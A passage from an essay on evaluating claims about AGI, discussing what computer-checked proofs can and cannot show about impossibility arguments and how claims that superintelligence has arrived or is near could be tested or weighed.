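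Checking a long proof used to take years. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture that the usual way of stacking oranges is the densest possible. Twelve referees spent several years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but that they couldn't check all of the computer calculations. In 2003 Hales began a project to have computers check the whole proof, which took his team 11 years. In 2026 Anthropic's agents took 11 days to do the same for Fermat's Last Theorem.

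The argument for the Infinite Choice Barrier is far shorter than either of these proofs, so someone with a rigorous proof that AGI is impossible could probably produce a computer-checked version quickly. They would first have to state exactly what they were assuming, which any proof requires.

However, a proof checker can't verify that a definition means what its name suggests, or that an axiom is true of the world. Suppose an author defines "AGI" as a program that can decide whether any given program will stop. Lean would accept a correct proof that no AGI exists, but nobody is trying to build such a program. An author could also adopt the axiom that human judgement is uncomputable and then prove in a few lines that no computer can reproduce it. Von Neumann's deduction would pass too, if his premise about averages were one of the axioms.

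Schlereth now lists a 2026 version of the argument as machine-verified in Coq, another proof checker. If Coq accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms. Readers would still need to check whether the theorem is about human-level performance or perfection, and whether any axiom assumes that people can do something no algorithm can. A formal version makes this easier to check because Schlereth has to write out the definitions and axioms.

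### Claims that superintelligence is near or already here

The same standards apply to people who announce that superintelligence has arrived or soon will. Their evidence can be impossible to check in the same ways. A company may say that it has an extraordinary system but keep it secret. It may give "superintelligence" its own meaning, or publish a short demonstration that leaves out the failures. It may also claim that the system has a deep understanding that no test can measure.

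A claim that a machine can do something is easier to support than a claim that no machine ever could, because the machine can produce results. If someone says they have a secret method for factoring large numbers, anyone can send them a number with hundreds of digits and check the answer by multiplication, without learning anything about the method. A company with a secret mathematical AI can likewise publish computer-checked proofs of open conjectures. To show that the system was a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, outsiders would need to choose a wide range of tasks, agree on the pass mark in advance and run the tests themselves. They could do this under a confidentiality agreement if releasing the system would be dangerous.

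A claim that superintelligence is *near* is a forecast, and the forecaster often cites internal results that nobody else has seen. The claim is stronger evidence the less likely the forecaster would be to make it if it were false. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of AI executives would say superintelligence was near if it were, and 50% would say so even if it weren't, because saying so attracts investors. Hearing one of them say it should raise a 20% estimate only to about 23%. Claims by a sceptic who has built a career on predicting the opposite should be discounted in the same way.
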